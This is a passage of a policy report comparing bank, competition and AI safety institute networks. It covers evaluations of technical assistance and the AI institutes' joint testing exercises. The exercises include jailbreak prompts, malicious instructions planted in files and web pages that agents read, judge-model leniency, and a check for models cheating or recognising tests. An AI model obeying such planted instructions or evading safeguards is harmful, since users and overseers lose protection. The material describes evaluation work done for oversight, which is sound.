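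A partner must also be able to protect secrets. Agencies want to know whether a foreign court could order the release of their documents, and whether the other country might use them to imprison someone for conduct that is not a crime in their own country. A small agency can help address these concerns at little expense by publishing its confidentiality rules. Only a few agencies in the survey reported having done so.

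The hardest condition for a small agency to meet is having something to offer in return. The data hub admits supervisors that bring data on the largest banks, which a small country cannot do. Elsewhere, local access can be very useful to other agencies. Italian officials inspected companies in Italy for Lithuania's competition authority in 2013, and in 2017 the Lithuanian authority worked with Latvia's on inspections in Latvia. Agencies also value help with court records that are not online or are in an unfamiliar language. In banking, the host supervisor sees how a group's policies work in the local subsidiary, and home supervisors told the Basel Committee that they benefited from hearing about this.

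## Evaluations of training and technical assistance

Agencies share know-how more freely than anything else, and it reaches new agencies mainly through training and technical assistance. Regulator networks and their richer members have supplied a lot of both since the 1990s, but have seldom checked whether the recipients became better regulators.

### What the networks offer and who pays

The International Competition Network counted more than 180 people from 41 countries at its cartel workshop in Seoul in November 2025. Its *Statement of Achievements 2024/2025* (2025) reports that the previous year's workshop in Mexico City drew over 200 specialists from 42 agencies. A web seminar on finding cartels through email and messaging data drew 268 people over two sessions. Members maintain a manual on fighting cartels and in 2025 revised its chapter on raids for the first time since 2009.

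The ICN's online video course, Training on Demand, includes a module of advice for new agencies. *(Nearly) A Century with the ICN* (Coppola, Kraus and colleagues, 2020), by five officials of the American Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares the course to a virtual university. In 2026 the Greek, Italian and Hong Kong authorities added a collection of free training materials sorted by topic, which UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, is helping to distribute. The three authorities plan to turn the collection into an online toolkit that can also measure how well the training works.

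A host agency organises each workshop, and officials from a few members write the manuals. The 2024–25 statement gives attendance but no costs.

Help for a single agency usually needs an outside donor. The American programme began in the early 1990s with money from USAID, the US foreign aid agency, which the government closed in 2025. By 2009 the programme had sent more than 400 missions to over 50 countries, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Charting the Future Course of International Technical Assistance* (2009). Some missions commented on a draft law, and others placed an experienced official in the new agency as a resident adviser. Donors sometimes chose countries for geopolitical reasons and passed over those that would have benefited most.

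Bank supervisors receive similar help. The Financial Stability Institute runs seminars and online courses on the Basel standards. The IMF has regional centres, including one in Dar es Salaam that advises central banks in Kenya, Tanzania and neighbouring countries. The IMF, donor governments and the countries served share the cost of these centres. Recipients at competition agencies have said in interviews what they thought of the help.

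### What recipients rated useful

The International Competition Network (2003) first surveyed givers and receivers of assistance in 2002–03. Recipients were satisfied with every kind of help, so the answers could not show which kind worked best. Many, though, asked for more hands-on casework training, or as one put it, "less theory, more practice".

A second study, the International Competition Network's *Assessing Technical Assistance for Competition Policy* (2005), drew on interviews with 37 agencies, held in four languages between November 2004 and March 2005. Interviewers asked 34 agency heads or senior officials about all the help their agency had received, and asked staff about 34 specific projects they had taken part in. The agencies were small, with a median budget of about $760,000 a year and an average of 35 professionals working on competition. The table shows how each group rated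 the effectiveness of each kind of help, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Kind of help | Agency heads | Staff who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, such as computers | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Short advisory visits | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Study visits abroad | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Seminars and workshops | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Help with drafting laws | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Long-term advisers | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Academic studies of the economy | 4.4 | 5.7 |

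Heads rated equipment highest, while staff rated it lowest. Heads notice new computers, whereas resident advisers work mostly with the staff. These rankings are uncertain because only 12 heads and nine staff rated equipment, and the only statistically significant difference was between long-term advisers and academic studies. Opinions on long-term advisers also varied more than the averages suggest. A fifth of the heads who had received one gave a score below 4.

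After the seminars, 14 of 18 people asked reported that someone from their agency had contacted another participant for advice on enforcement. This benefit is easier to verify than a score, and it matters because agencies prefer to cooperate with partners they already know.

Long-term advisers had strong supporters at the 2008 workshop on which the American agencies based their report. Speakers valued having someone in the office at "the teachable moment", when staff are struggling with a real case. They also warned that an adviser who does the investigating may win the case but leave the staff no better prepared for the next one. Recipients rated current employment in a competition agency 6.5 out of 7 as a reason for choosing an adviser, and nationality 2.5.

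### Satisfaction and later performance

In the ICN's survey, 24 of the 34 staff members gave their project one of the top two scores for quality, and 21 did so for its effect on the agency. Fewer gave top scores on more specific questions, with 44% doing so for the agency's ability to handle complex cases and 29% for the speed of its work.

Twelve respondents reported that their agency could now take on cases that would have been impossible without the project. Six, five of whom were among the twelve, reported that it could take cases in new sectors. So at most 13 projects led to a new kind of case, and at least 11 of the 24 highly rated projects did not. Some of the projects that did not may have had another purpose, such as drafting a law.

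The ICN concluded that recipients' satisfaction did not necessarily depend on a project's effect on performance. Seven people rated the quality of their project in a higher band than its effect, and four did the reverse. (The ICN printed these two shares the other way round, which contradicts its own totals.) But both ratings are opinions held by the same person. The ICN defended the use of opinions by citing research in which business managers judged their firms' performance fairly accurately. Managers can check their impressions against sales and profits, but competition agencies have no comparable figures.

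The projects also came from a list that donors and recipients had helped to compile, which probably left out some failures. The ICN wanted interviewers with no link to the institutions that gave the help, but could not find enough. Four of the nine interviewers worked for the FTC, a major provider, though none interviewed people about a programme they had worked on.

Several later studies used the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *The effectiveness of technical assistance, socio-economic development and the absorptive capacity* (Evenett, 2006) found that the effect of each kind of help depended on the country's level of development and the agency's capacity to absorb it. *Exporting Knowledge Through Technical Assistance and Capacity Building* (Sokol and Stiegert, 2010) focused on long-term advisers and short visits. It found that agencies benefited most when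 their head ranked at least as high as a minister and when they were free to choose which cases to pursue. Help from a single country also did more for an agency's broader mission than help from an international organisation. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract Lambert reprinted in *Evaluating "Long Term Advisors" and "Short Term Interventions"* (2008), found that long-term advisers did more than short visits to prepare agencies for new kinds of work and for confronting cartels.

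These conclusions are plausible but rest on little data. When the ICN published its survey, it had 11 detailed interviews about long-term advisers and 11 about short visits, which it considered too few to analyse. It planned to collect more, but Sokol and Stiegert probably still estimated their three-equation model from a very small sample.

None of these studies followed agencies from before they received help until some years afterwards. The ICN had a partial baseline in its data sheets, which recorded each agency's cases, fines and appeals. They showed, for example, that seven agencies had imposed fines in 2003 without collecting any. Gathering the same data again a few years later would have shown whether agencies that received advisers improved more than the others. Evenett and Hijzen's regression could not establish whether assistance raised conformity with the merger practices. In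 2009 the American agencies accepted that they should evaluate their programmes more systematically, but said that good measures were hard to devise.

Hungary is the best-documented success. The FTC and the Justice Department helped its competition authority for about 12 years with resident advisers, seminars and remote consultations, and the EU also invested heavily. William Kovacic, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in *Lucky Trip?* (Kovacic, 2007) that the authority had become one of the most respected and was advising newer agencies in its region. But Hungary was also preparing to join the EU, which gave its government a strong reason to build a good agency. Most countries that receive help have no comparable incentive.

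Results outside competition law are no more encouraging. *The Effectiveness of Technical Assistance in Middle Income Countries*, a research summary published by the British government, describes such programmes as largely unsatisfactory, particularly given their cost.

### Why the gains are often lost

Many trained people leave. About 9% of professional staff left the agencies in the ICN's survey in 2003. If trained staff leave at that rate, 62% would remain after five years. At one national competition council, UNCTAD found turnover of 28.2% in 2022, a rate at which 19% would remain after five years. The true share could be lower still, because training makes it easier to find a better-paid job. Only about half of the council's approved posts were filled, and UNCTAD warned that much of what earlier assistance had achieved could be lost. In some agencies, the ICN's interviewers could not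 find anyone who remembered the project they were asking about. Speakers at the American workshop therefore recommended training people who could train others, and leaving behind textbooks and practice cases.

Help can also come too early. The International Competition Network's *Findings Related to Technical Assistance for Newer Competition Agencies* (2007) recommends short visits, introductory seminars and help with drafting laws for new agencies, and long-term advisers and study visits for more established ones. A new agency may be unable to absorb everything a resident adviser can teach, and a study visit takes away the few people it needs to get started. Some seminars may also have come too early. Of the 22 that the ICN examined in 2005, 17 covered cartels, but only 11 of 29 agencies had opened a cartel case in 2003. Some of the other 18 may have needed the training before they could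 open one, but staff with no case to work on soon forget what they learned. An AI institute that sent an adviser to Kenya today would face the same difficulty because Kenya has no institute for the adviser to join.

Kovacic, who had advised 15 countries and helped to lead the ICN's study, thought donors' impatience was as damaging as their ignorance of local conditions. Many donors considered a year or two "long-term". In Mongolia, a donor paid for work on the country's first competition law and withdrew once parliament passed it. The project succeeded on paper, but the donor spent nothing on putting the law into effect.

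Advisers often brought solutions from their own countries. In the late 1990s, the World Bank held a conference in New Delhi on competition policy in East Africa and South Asia. A North American lawyer described how statistical models built on shop scanner data had helped the FTC decide to challenge a merger, and the official from Bangladesh whispered to Kovacic, "We don't have scanner data."

None of these problems would show up in attendance figures. The 22 people the ICN interviewed about seminars had attended, on average, 13 donor-run seminars at home and six to seven elsewhere in their region within three years. Kovacic remembered a political appointee who came to a fourth basic introduction to competition law and would be counted as four participants.

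The ICN has sometimes looked for better evidence. In a 2010–11 review, 39 members reported using the cartel manual, which is more useful to know than how many attended a launch. But in 2025 members indefinitely postponed a web seminar to promote the use of existing guidance on dominant firms, and said they might revive it if enough members were interested. According to Coppola and colleagues, the former ICN chair David Lewis argued that a network built on persuasion should judge itself by whether members understand one another better and whether experienced agencies pass on what they have learned, not by the standards of bodies that make binding rules. A seminar could meet both of these aims, which are reasonable for a forum, without changing how any agency handles a case.

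### Whether assistance exports the donor's model

Critics also object on political grounds, arguing that rich countries use assistance to spread their own law. In *Can WTO Technical Assistance and Capacity-Building Serve Developing Countries?*, Shaffer (2006) considers whether assistance with trade law could widen poorer countries' choices or merely help them carry out commitments that benefit their richer partners. A presentation at UNCTAD on assistance to competition agencies listed "economic imperialism" among donors' possible motives, alongside altruism and a belief in competition.

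The ICN's survey gives the critics some support. Seminar speakers drew more of their examples from their own countries than from the recipient's. Where the donor had not first assessed the agency's needs, recipients rated the donor's influence over the project higher than their own (5.6 against 4.8 out of 7). Recipients' influence was almost uncorrelated with whether a project took account of local conditions (r = 0.06).

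Supporters reply that recipients ask for this help and are free to adapt it. The American agencies hold that a good programme follows the recipient's needs rather than the donor's priorities, and they would prefer to call it cooperation because the providers learn too. Hughes (2020), writing from within the FTC in *Antitrust and developing and emerging economies*, says its programme aims to change a country's culture and public policies as well as its competition agency, a statement critics could also cite to support their case.

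The survey supports the defenders on other points. Across all the projects, recipients thought they had more influence on the design than either the provider or the donor did. They did not rate advisers more highly for knowing local conditions well. The ICN's explanation is that companies respond to incentives in much the same way everywhere, so the same economics applies even where the law differs. But recipients' ratings cannot settle the argument, since people trained in one model may come to regard it as simply good practice. Jones saw this happen to central bankers who had worked at the IMF or the World Bank.

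On this evidence, advisers tend to bring their own country's model, but the host country often doesn't adopt it. In 1993 a group of American securities lawyers spent a week in Mongolia and left a foot-high stack of US laws and regulations for its new stock exchange, which opened one day a week. The official who received the stack asked for more, as long as it was printed on one side. Kovacic learned that Mongolia was short of paper and the ministry planned to use the backs. There is better evidence of this kind of waste than of harm from countries following a foreign model too closely, although a wasted programme uses up money and staff time that a small agency could have spent on something else.

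Recipients seem to gain more control when the donor assesses their needs first. In the 20 projects where donors did this, recipients rated their own influence at 6.3 and the donor's at 4.5. Agencies can also get help from others in more similar circumstances. Of the 33 agencies asked, most of which had received assistance, 19 had also given it, usually by speaking at conferences. At least two had sent a long-term adviser abroad.

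## What the AI institutes' joint tests and guidance show

Competition officials who received training asked for less theory and more casework. The AI institutes started with casework in the form of joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same evaluation on the same models and compare methods and results. The network published three of these exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and its first guidance document a year later. The reports are more direct evidence than a survey of agencies because they include scores, settings and some of the mistakes the teams made. But the institutes wrote about their own work and probably described the lead institutes' part more fully than anyone else's.

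### The three exercises

The last row of the table comes from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which used the published reports to record each member's role.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, all unnamed |
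| Tests | School maths, reading, exam questions | Harmful requests; hacking | Data leaks and fraud; hacking |
| Languages | 14 (exam questions) | 10 | 9 |
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Members that ran models | The three leads | The three leads, Australia | The two leads, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), technical staff from the three lead institutes met weekly during the pilot. They ran a freely available model on three public tests, knowing that good models already scored near the top on some of them. This was acceptable because the pilot was meant to compare the testers rather than the models.

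The multilingual exercise examined whether models refuse harmful requests equally well in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes put together 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its rules). They translated the prompts into nine languages besides English, though some languages got only part of the set. On average, human annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time.

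Britain led the separate hacking part of the joint tests, summarised in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This part tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of hacking tasks, and on an internal benchmark from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations.

The third exercise covered agents, which are models that plan and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks on data leaks and fraud, which the institutes ran in English and eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. Others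 were vague enough that a careless agent might send private information to the wrong person. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or, in some cases, by using its tools badly. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks.

For the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two more models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. For example, raising the limit on how much text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) hardly improved its success rate. Repeating a task mattered more. On Intercode, the easier of the two task sets, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them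 on others, so a single attempt at each of these could have produced either result. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts. But the main results on data leaks and fraud come from a single run for each model and language.

### One model, several scores

In the pilot, all three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems. Each first showed it eight solved problems and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the American test and 89.9% in Singapore's.

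The teams exchanged their code and the model's answers and read them together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way each team's program picked the final number out of the text. If the model needs 300 tokens to reach the answer 42 but the limit is 250, the text stops before "42" appears. The program then finds no answer or picks up the wrong number, and the problem counts as an error. Once the teams matched both, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%. Britain's score was 94.8%. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between Britain and the United States is larger than their combined margins of error (0.6 and 0.5), perhaps because the British team used different solved examples.

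The reading test consisted of questions about a passage, including some with no answer in the passage. This time the teams deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives.

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
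| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The teams' maths scores were nearly the same. Their reading scores differed, but each is valid. The American team had spent more time finding a prompt that worked well, so its score better reflects what the model can do, while the British score may better reflect what an ordinary user would get. The members agreed to explain the difference rather than settle on one figure. They found that reporting a range of scores across different prompts describes a model more fully, and that teams should document their choices.

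Translation can change a score too. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by Canadian law and the customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt concerned T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, on which Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so it no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law. Agents are harder to test because translators must also decide which parts of a tool's code to translate. If they change a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the tool cannot find that person. Such errors sometimes made tools fail and could make an agent look less safe in one language than in another.

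The third source of variation is the judge, which is often another language model because reading thousands of responses takes people a long time. In the multilingual exercise, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The judge model accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test. The judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

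Disagreement was higher for agents, averaging about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Suppose that humans pass an agent on 72 of 156 tasks (46%) and the judge disagrees with them on 36 (23%). If the humans failed the agent on all 36, the judge gives it a score of 108 out of 156, or 69%. If the humans passed it on all 36, the judge gives it 23%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, so a government that relied on them would probably think an agent safer than it was. Better judge models may since have narrowed the gap, but testers can only know this by checking them against people.

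The institutes changed their methods between joint tests. After the pilot, they settled the prompts for the hacking tests in advance and ran them all in Inspect, Britain's open-source testing software, which saved time. After the multilingual exercise, they used two judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so they wouldn't influence the human annotators. These changes are evidence of implementation, which the surveys of competition authorities rarely captured. But they cover only the institutes' joint work, and nobody has published a comparison of how each institute tested models on its own before and after the joint tests.

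Errors still got into the published results. In the full report on agents, higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) reduced Model E's success but did not affect Model F's. *International joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's summary of the same results, reports the reverse, presumably because someone swapped the labels. Outsiders can't repeat the test to find out which version is right, because the institutes did not name the models.

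### Who led and who annotated

Adan and colleagues counted how often each member led all or part of an exercise, ran models, and designed something new, such as a set of tasks or a way of scoring them. They counted leading as designing.

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it designed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
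| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Market size does not explain this ranking, since Singapore led as often as Britain, and larger members used its testing platform, Moonshot, and followed its annotation guides. Simmons's emphasis on expertise fits the ranking better than Drezner's on market size, although Singapore is also rich and had already funded a research centre.

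The number of members running models rose from three to four to six. France, South Korea and the EU moved from annotating or commenting on results to running tests of their own. France also improved on the method of the lead institute, Singapore, whose prompt asked the judge models to identify the type of task before grading it. The testers already knew the type, and France wrote a version without this step. This looks like growing capacity, but these three members may have had the skills all along. Japan moved in the opposite direction, from leading in the multilingual exercise to translating and annotating in the agent exercise.

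Kenya's role in the joint tests grew, but it never ran a model itself. In the pilot, the American institute found that Llama did much worse in Swahili than in English, and there is no record of any Kenyan taking part in that analysis. In the multilingual exercise, Kenyan staff annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them. In the agent exercise, they wrote ten of the roughly 80 fraud tasks, covering subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools the tasks needed. They also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, annotated the results and helped to analyse the records of the hacking tests. Apart from the leads, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform.

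The other institutes needed Kenya's contribution. The judge models' verdicts differed from those of humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and discovering this for Kiswahili required people who could read it. Agencies with few resources find it hard to offer anything in return for help, but Kenya could offer knowledge of Kiswahili and of local fraud that the others lacked.

Adan and colleagues nevertheless class Kenya's role in both exercises as "extractive collaboration", in which one side contributes labour or data and the other controls the computers, the scoring and the framework. They found no record that Kenya could rerun the tests or continue them by itself. They want each participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least part of an exercise and be free to publish its own results. They acknowledge that the reports cannot show whether Kenya chose its role. Canada,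 a rich country, did much the same work as Kenya and may have specialised by agreement.

Central control also has a practical advantage that they underrate. The pilot needed weekly meetings to reconcile three teams' settings, and reconciling nine teams' settings would have taken far longer. The multilingual exercise offers a compromise, in which Singapore ran every language and Australia and Japan then each independently reran one to check the results. Kenya could do this for Kiswahili. Anyone can download the models used in that exercise, and the prompts are public, so Kenya would need computing power and staff time more than permission.

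Kenya's capacity also depends on very few people, since the reports on both exercises list the same four Kenyan contributors. Adan and colleagues say Kenya has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no dedicated computing power. This is more than one would expect from the national strategy, which includes an institute only as a possibility. Australia spread the work more widely by drawing on researchers at five outside bodies, including its national science agency and a university.

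### The American absence

The United States became less involved over time. It led the pilot with Britain and Singapore, but in the multilingual exercise it only gave input on the analysis of the hacking tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) omits the United States from the list of participants, although the network's summary mentions its input.

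The American centre did not take part in the agent exercise. Neither Seah and colleagues nor the Australian department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists it as a participant. The only American contribution on record is software, the centre's version of Cybench, which the British, Australian and EU teams used. The reports do not explain the centre's absence, but the US government had renamed it and changed its instructions in June 2025, a month before the results came out.

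The exercise was still the largest the network had run, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the results accompanied a meeting of the members in Vancouver. So the members could develop methods without the United States, which has most of the leading developers. This was an easy case, though, because the tests only needed American companies' models that anyone could use.

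The network had not published another exercise by October 2026, according to Adan and colleagues, but two members continued on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested whether agents protect sensitive information during 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee. They chose the subject because agents in the earlier exercise had struggled with sensitive data even without being attacked. Smaller projects like this are easier to organise, but they leave out members that have little to contribute.

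### From consensus to guidance

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute lists. Evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them
- match the test settings to the purpose
- check the quality of their results
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
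- show how certain and how general the results are
- consider different languages and cultures

Few testers would object to any of these, and members gave up little by agreeing to them. The network also listed five questions its members had not agreed on, including what evaluators should keep secret and whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed with more specific guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is meant for third-party evaluators (testers other than the developer), especially new ones. The AI Security Institute divides the advice into four parts.

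The opening part covers how to choose a test. Evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure, then check that the questions measure it, are neither too easy nor too hard, and are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

The advice on comparability is that evaluators should always grade different models in the same way. They may prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weak. By this standard, the American team's extra work on its prompt in the pilot's reading test was reasonable if the aim was to find the model's best performance.

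Testers trying to draw out a model's full abilities, a process called elicitation, may keep adjusting a prompt until the score stops rising and end up with one that works only on those particular questions. The guidance therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 1,000 questions, a team might explore with 5, adjust its prompts on 750, and use the remaining 245 only once, for the final score. This makes the score fairer but less precise. If the model gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way on 245 questions, compared with 2.5 on all 1,000. The network calls this split a rule of thumb, and a team with a very large test could use a smaller share for adjusting prompts.

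The last part covers running the test. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, keep complete records, repeat each question, and read some of the answers themselves. They should compare a judge model's grades with human grades on a sample, and look for signs that the model being tested has cheated or recognised the test.

Much of this matches what the institutes learned in the joint exercises, although the guidance does not cite any of the three reports. It also leaves out much of what they tested. It covers only automated tests of a model's capabilities that someone else has already written. It excludes tests of safeguards, which made up most of the multilingual exercise, and refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. It also excludes the work the British institute is best known for, getting past a chatbot's refusal to discuss anthrax.

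The July guidance also gives no advice on translating a test or grading answers in several languages, although the members had agreed in February that this mattered and two of their three exercises had largely been about it. The guidance's narrow scope may explain this, but the omission affects the subject on which Kenya had contributed most.

### What to disclose and what to do first

Individual members wrote companion pieces on some of the open questions, and these carry less weight than a text agreed by all ten members. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with evaluators reporting the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty of the results, and any ties to the developer. In its example of why uncertainty matters, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly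 could plausibly score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a second model's score of 87 doesn't prove that the second model is better.

The Canadian institute would withhold test questions about weapons or cyberattacks and the details of successful jailbreaks, because both could help someone carry out an attack. It would also withhold ordinary test questions, which lose their value once they are public because developers may train new models on them. Evaluators could still share sensitive findings with the developer and with trusted governments, including members of the network.

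This division is sensible, but it would make small institutes more dependent on large ones. Kenya can download a public test, but it needs the owner's permission to use a private one, and the owner will want to know that Kenya can keep it secret. The joint exercises relied mostly on public tests, so they do not show whether members would grant each other this access.

The French institute, INESIA, wrote about how to work with little money, time or computing power. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first ask who will use the result, for which decision, and what finding would change that decision. They should then run quick, cheap tests and look more closely only where these suggest a problem. A small institute could use this advice immediately, though it would still lack the equipment to look more closely. The network's guidance explicitly leaves open which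 steps a poorly funded evaluator should prioritize.

### How American is the guidance?

The network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a US document on automated testing that was still a public draft. The guidance cites the draft about ten times, often for further detail, and takes its three principles of test design (comparability, realism and control of costs) from it. The bibliography also lists two other US government publications, along with government documents from Britain, Singapore and the EU.

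NIST had committed the American centre to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. It also wrote that the centre takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Together with the guidance, these statements look like the earlier game in which the large agency chooses first and the others follow. The Americans had a detailed draft before the members published any agreement, and using it was easier than writing another.

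But the text also reflects British and Singaporean work. The three sets of questions come from the British institute's protocol, and the guidance uses the British term "capability elicitation" where NIST writes "performance optimisation". It recommends Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as testing software. The network presents the passages on elicitation as its addition to the American work.

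It is also unclear whom the American influence harmed. Advice to keep complete records is as useful to a tester in Nairobi as to one in Washington. American developers probably gain if testers everywhere use methods the developers already know, but the testers probably gain too. The International Competition Network once postponed a text because one small agency objected to it, which showed that small members could affect the wording. The AI institutes have published no drafts or objections, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other members accepted the American text because it was good or because they had no alternative ready. The members plan to write about agents next. If they also try to settle how much evaluators should disclose about a company's model, American interests may be easier to see, since most of the leading companies are American.

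### Shared method without shared oversight

The joint tests show that institutes from different countries can get nearly the same result from the same model, and can explain the difference when they do not. This is an achievement in a field with no settled way of testing. But in the pilot, the teams closed the gap by exchanging code and reading the model's answers together. No one has tested whether written guidance alone could do the same. Two institutes could find out by testing one model separately, with only the guidance in common, and comparing their scores.

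The network has avoided using such results to make decisions about models, as oversight would require. Its summary of the multilingual exercise warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release. Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not disclose which one did worse. In the agent exercise, the institutes withheld the models' names. A regulator in a country outside the network would learn from these reports how to test a model, but not which models to worry about. None of the exercises is known to have involved an unreleased model, so they don't show whether members would warn each other about one.

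There is also no published score of how far members follow the guidance, either from self-assessment, as in the competition network, or from outside review, as in the Basel Committee. A reviewer would have little to grade, since the guidance is advice to third-party evaluators and the members have not promised to follow it themselves. So far, only participation in each exercise can be counted, and that is a poor measure of convergence.

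The European Union could be the first to give such methods some force. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to a footnote in the guidance. The EU's AI Office, which ran some of the hacking tests in the agent exercise, also helps to enforce the AI Act, so it is the one member that could use the shared methods when deciding whether a company has met its obligations.

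## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

The EU's AI Office is unusual in the AI institute network because it helps enforce a law. Nearly every bank supervisor and competition authority does so, which means members of the older networks began with an enforcement role that most AI institutes lack. Analogies between the networks are therefore weak evidence. Two networks can both lack a treaty and decide by consensus, yet get different results because their members inspect different things. The older record is a guide to AI only where the causes of success or failure are also present in AI. The table compares six conditions that affected how the older networks performed.

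| Condition | Banks | Competition cases | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the firms are | Foreign banks often own a licensed local subsidiary | Firms usually have local sales | Most leading developers are American or Chinese and serve other countries online |
| Agencies' legal powers | Demand records, restrict or close a bank | Compel evidence, fine firms, block mergers | Mostly none outside the EU |
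| Access to the thing inspected | A legal right | A legal right at home, often a waiver abroad | The developer's consent, if its government allows it |
| Reason for secrecy | Customers' privacy, fear of a bank run | Firms' prices and plans | Trade secrets, and findings that would help an attacker |
| Speed of change | Standards take a decade | Practices take a few years | New models every few months |
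| A poor state's gain | Trust of investors and foreign regulators | Training, contacts, fewer pointless filings | Warnings and testing skills |

### Firms abroad and agencies without powers

A foreign bank that wants Kenyan deposits usually needs a Kenyan licence and a local office, which the central bank can inspect. An American AI developer can serve Kenyan users from data centres abroad. Kenya could block the service, but Kenyan users would lose far more than the developer would. The right to exclude foreign firms, which gave small host countries some leverage over banks after BCCI collapsed, therefore gives them much less leverage over AI developers.

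The lesson that a small host country depends on the home supervisor also applies to AI. In banking, the home supervisor normally has both the legal right to see everything and the most expertise on its own banks, but in AI these are split between countries. The British institute has the most testing capacity, but it is in the position of a host for American models. The American government has the legal power, but its institute is small.

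The institutes' weak legal powers matter little for shared methods, since an institute rarely needs a new statute to change how it tests a model, but they matter much more for shared oversight. Few AI institutes could pass the securities regulators' entrance test today. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from developers, evaluate their general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to do so, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI.

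### Who controls access to a model

BCCI's supervisors relied too heavily on what the bank told them, but AI institutes depend far more on the companies they inspect, because a closed model runs on computers that its developer controls. In 2026 it became clear that the institutes also depend on the developer's government.

On 2 June Anthropic gave European bodies, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, access to Mythos 5, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Defenders can use such a model to find their own flaws before attackers do (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department, which also houses the American institute, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version for the general public. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including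 Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had accepted security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

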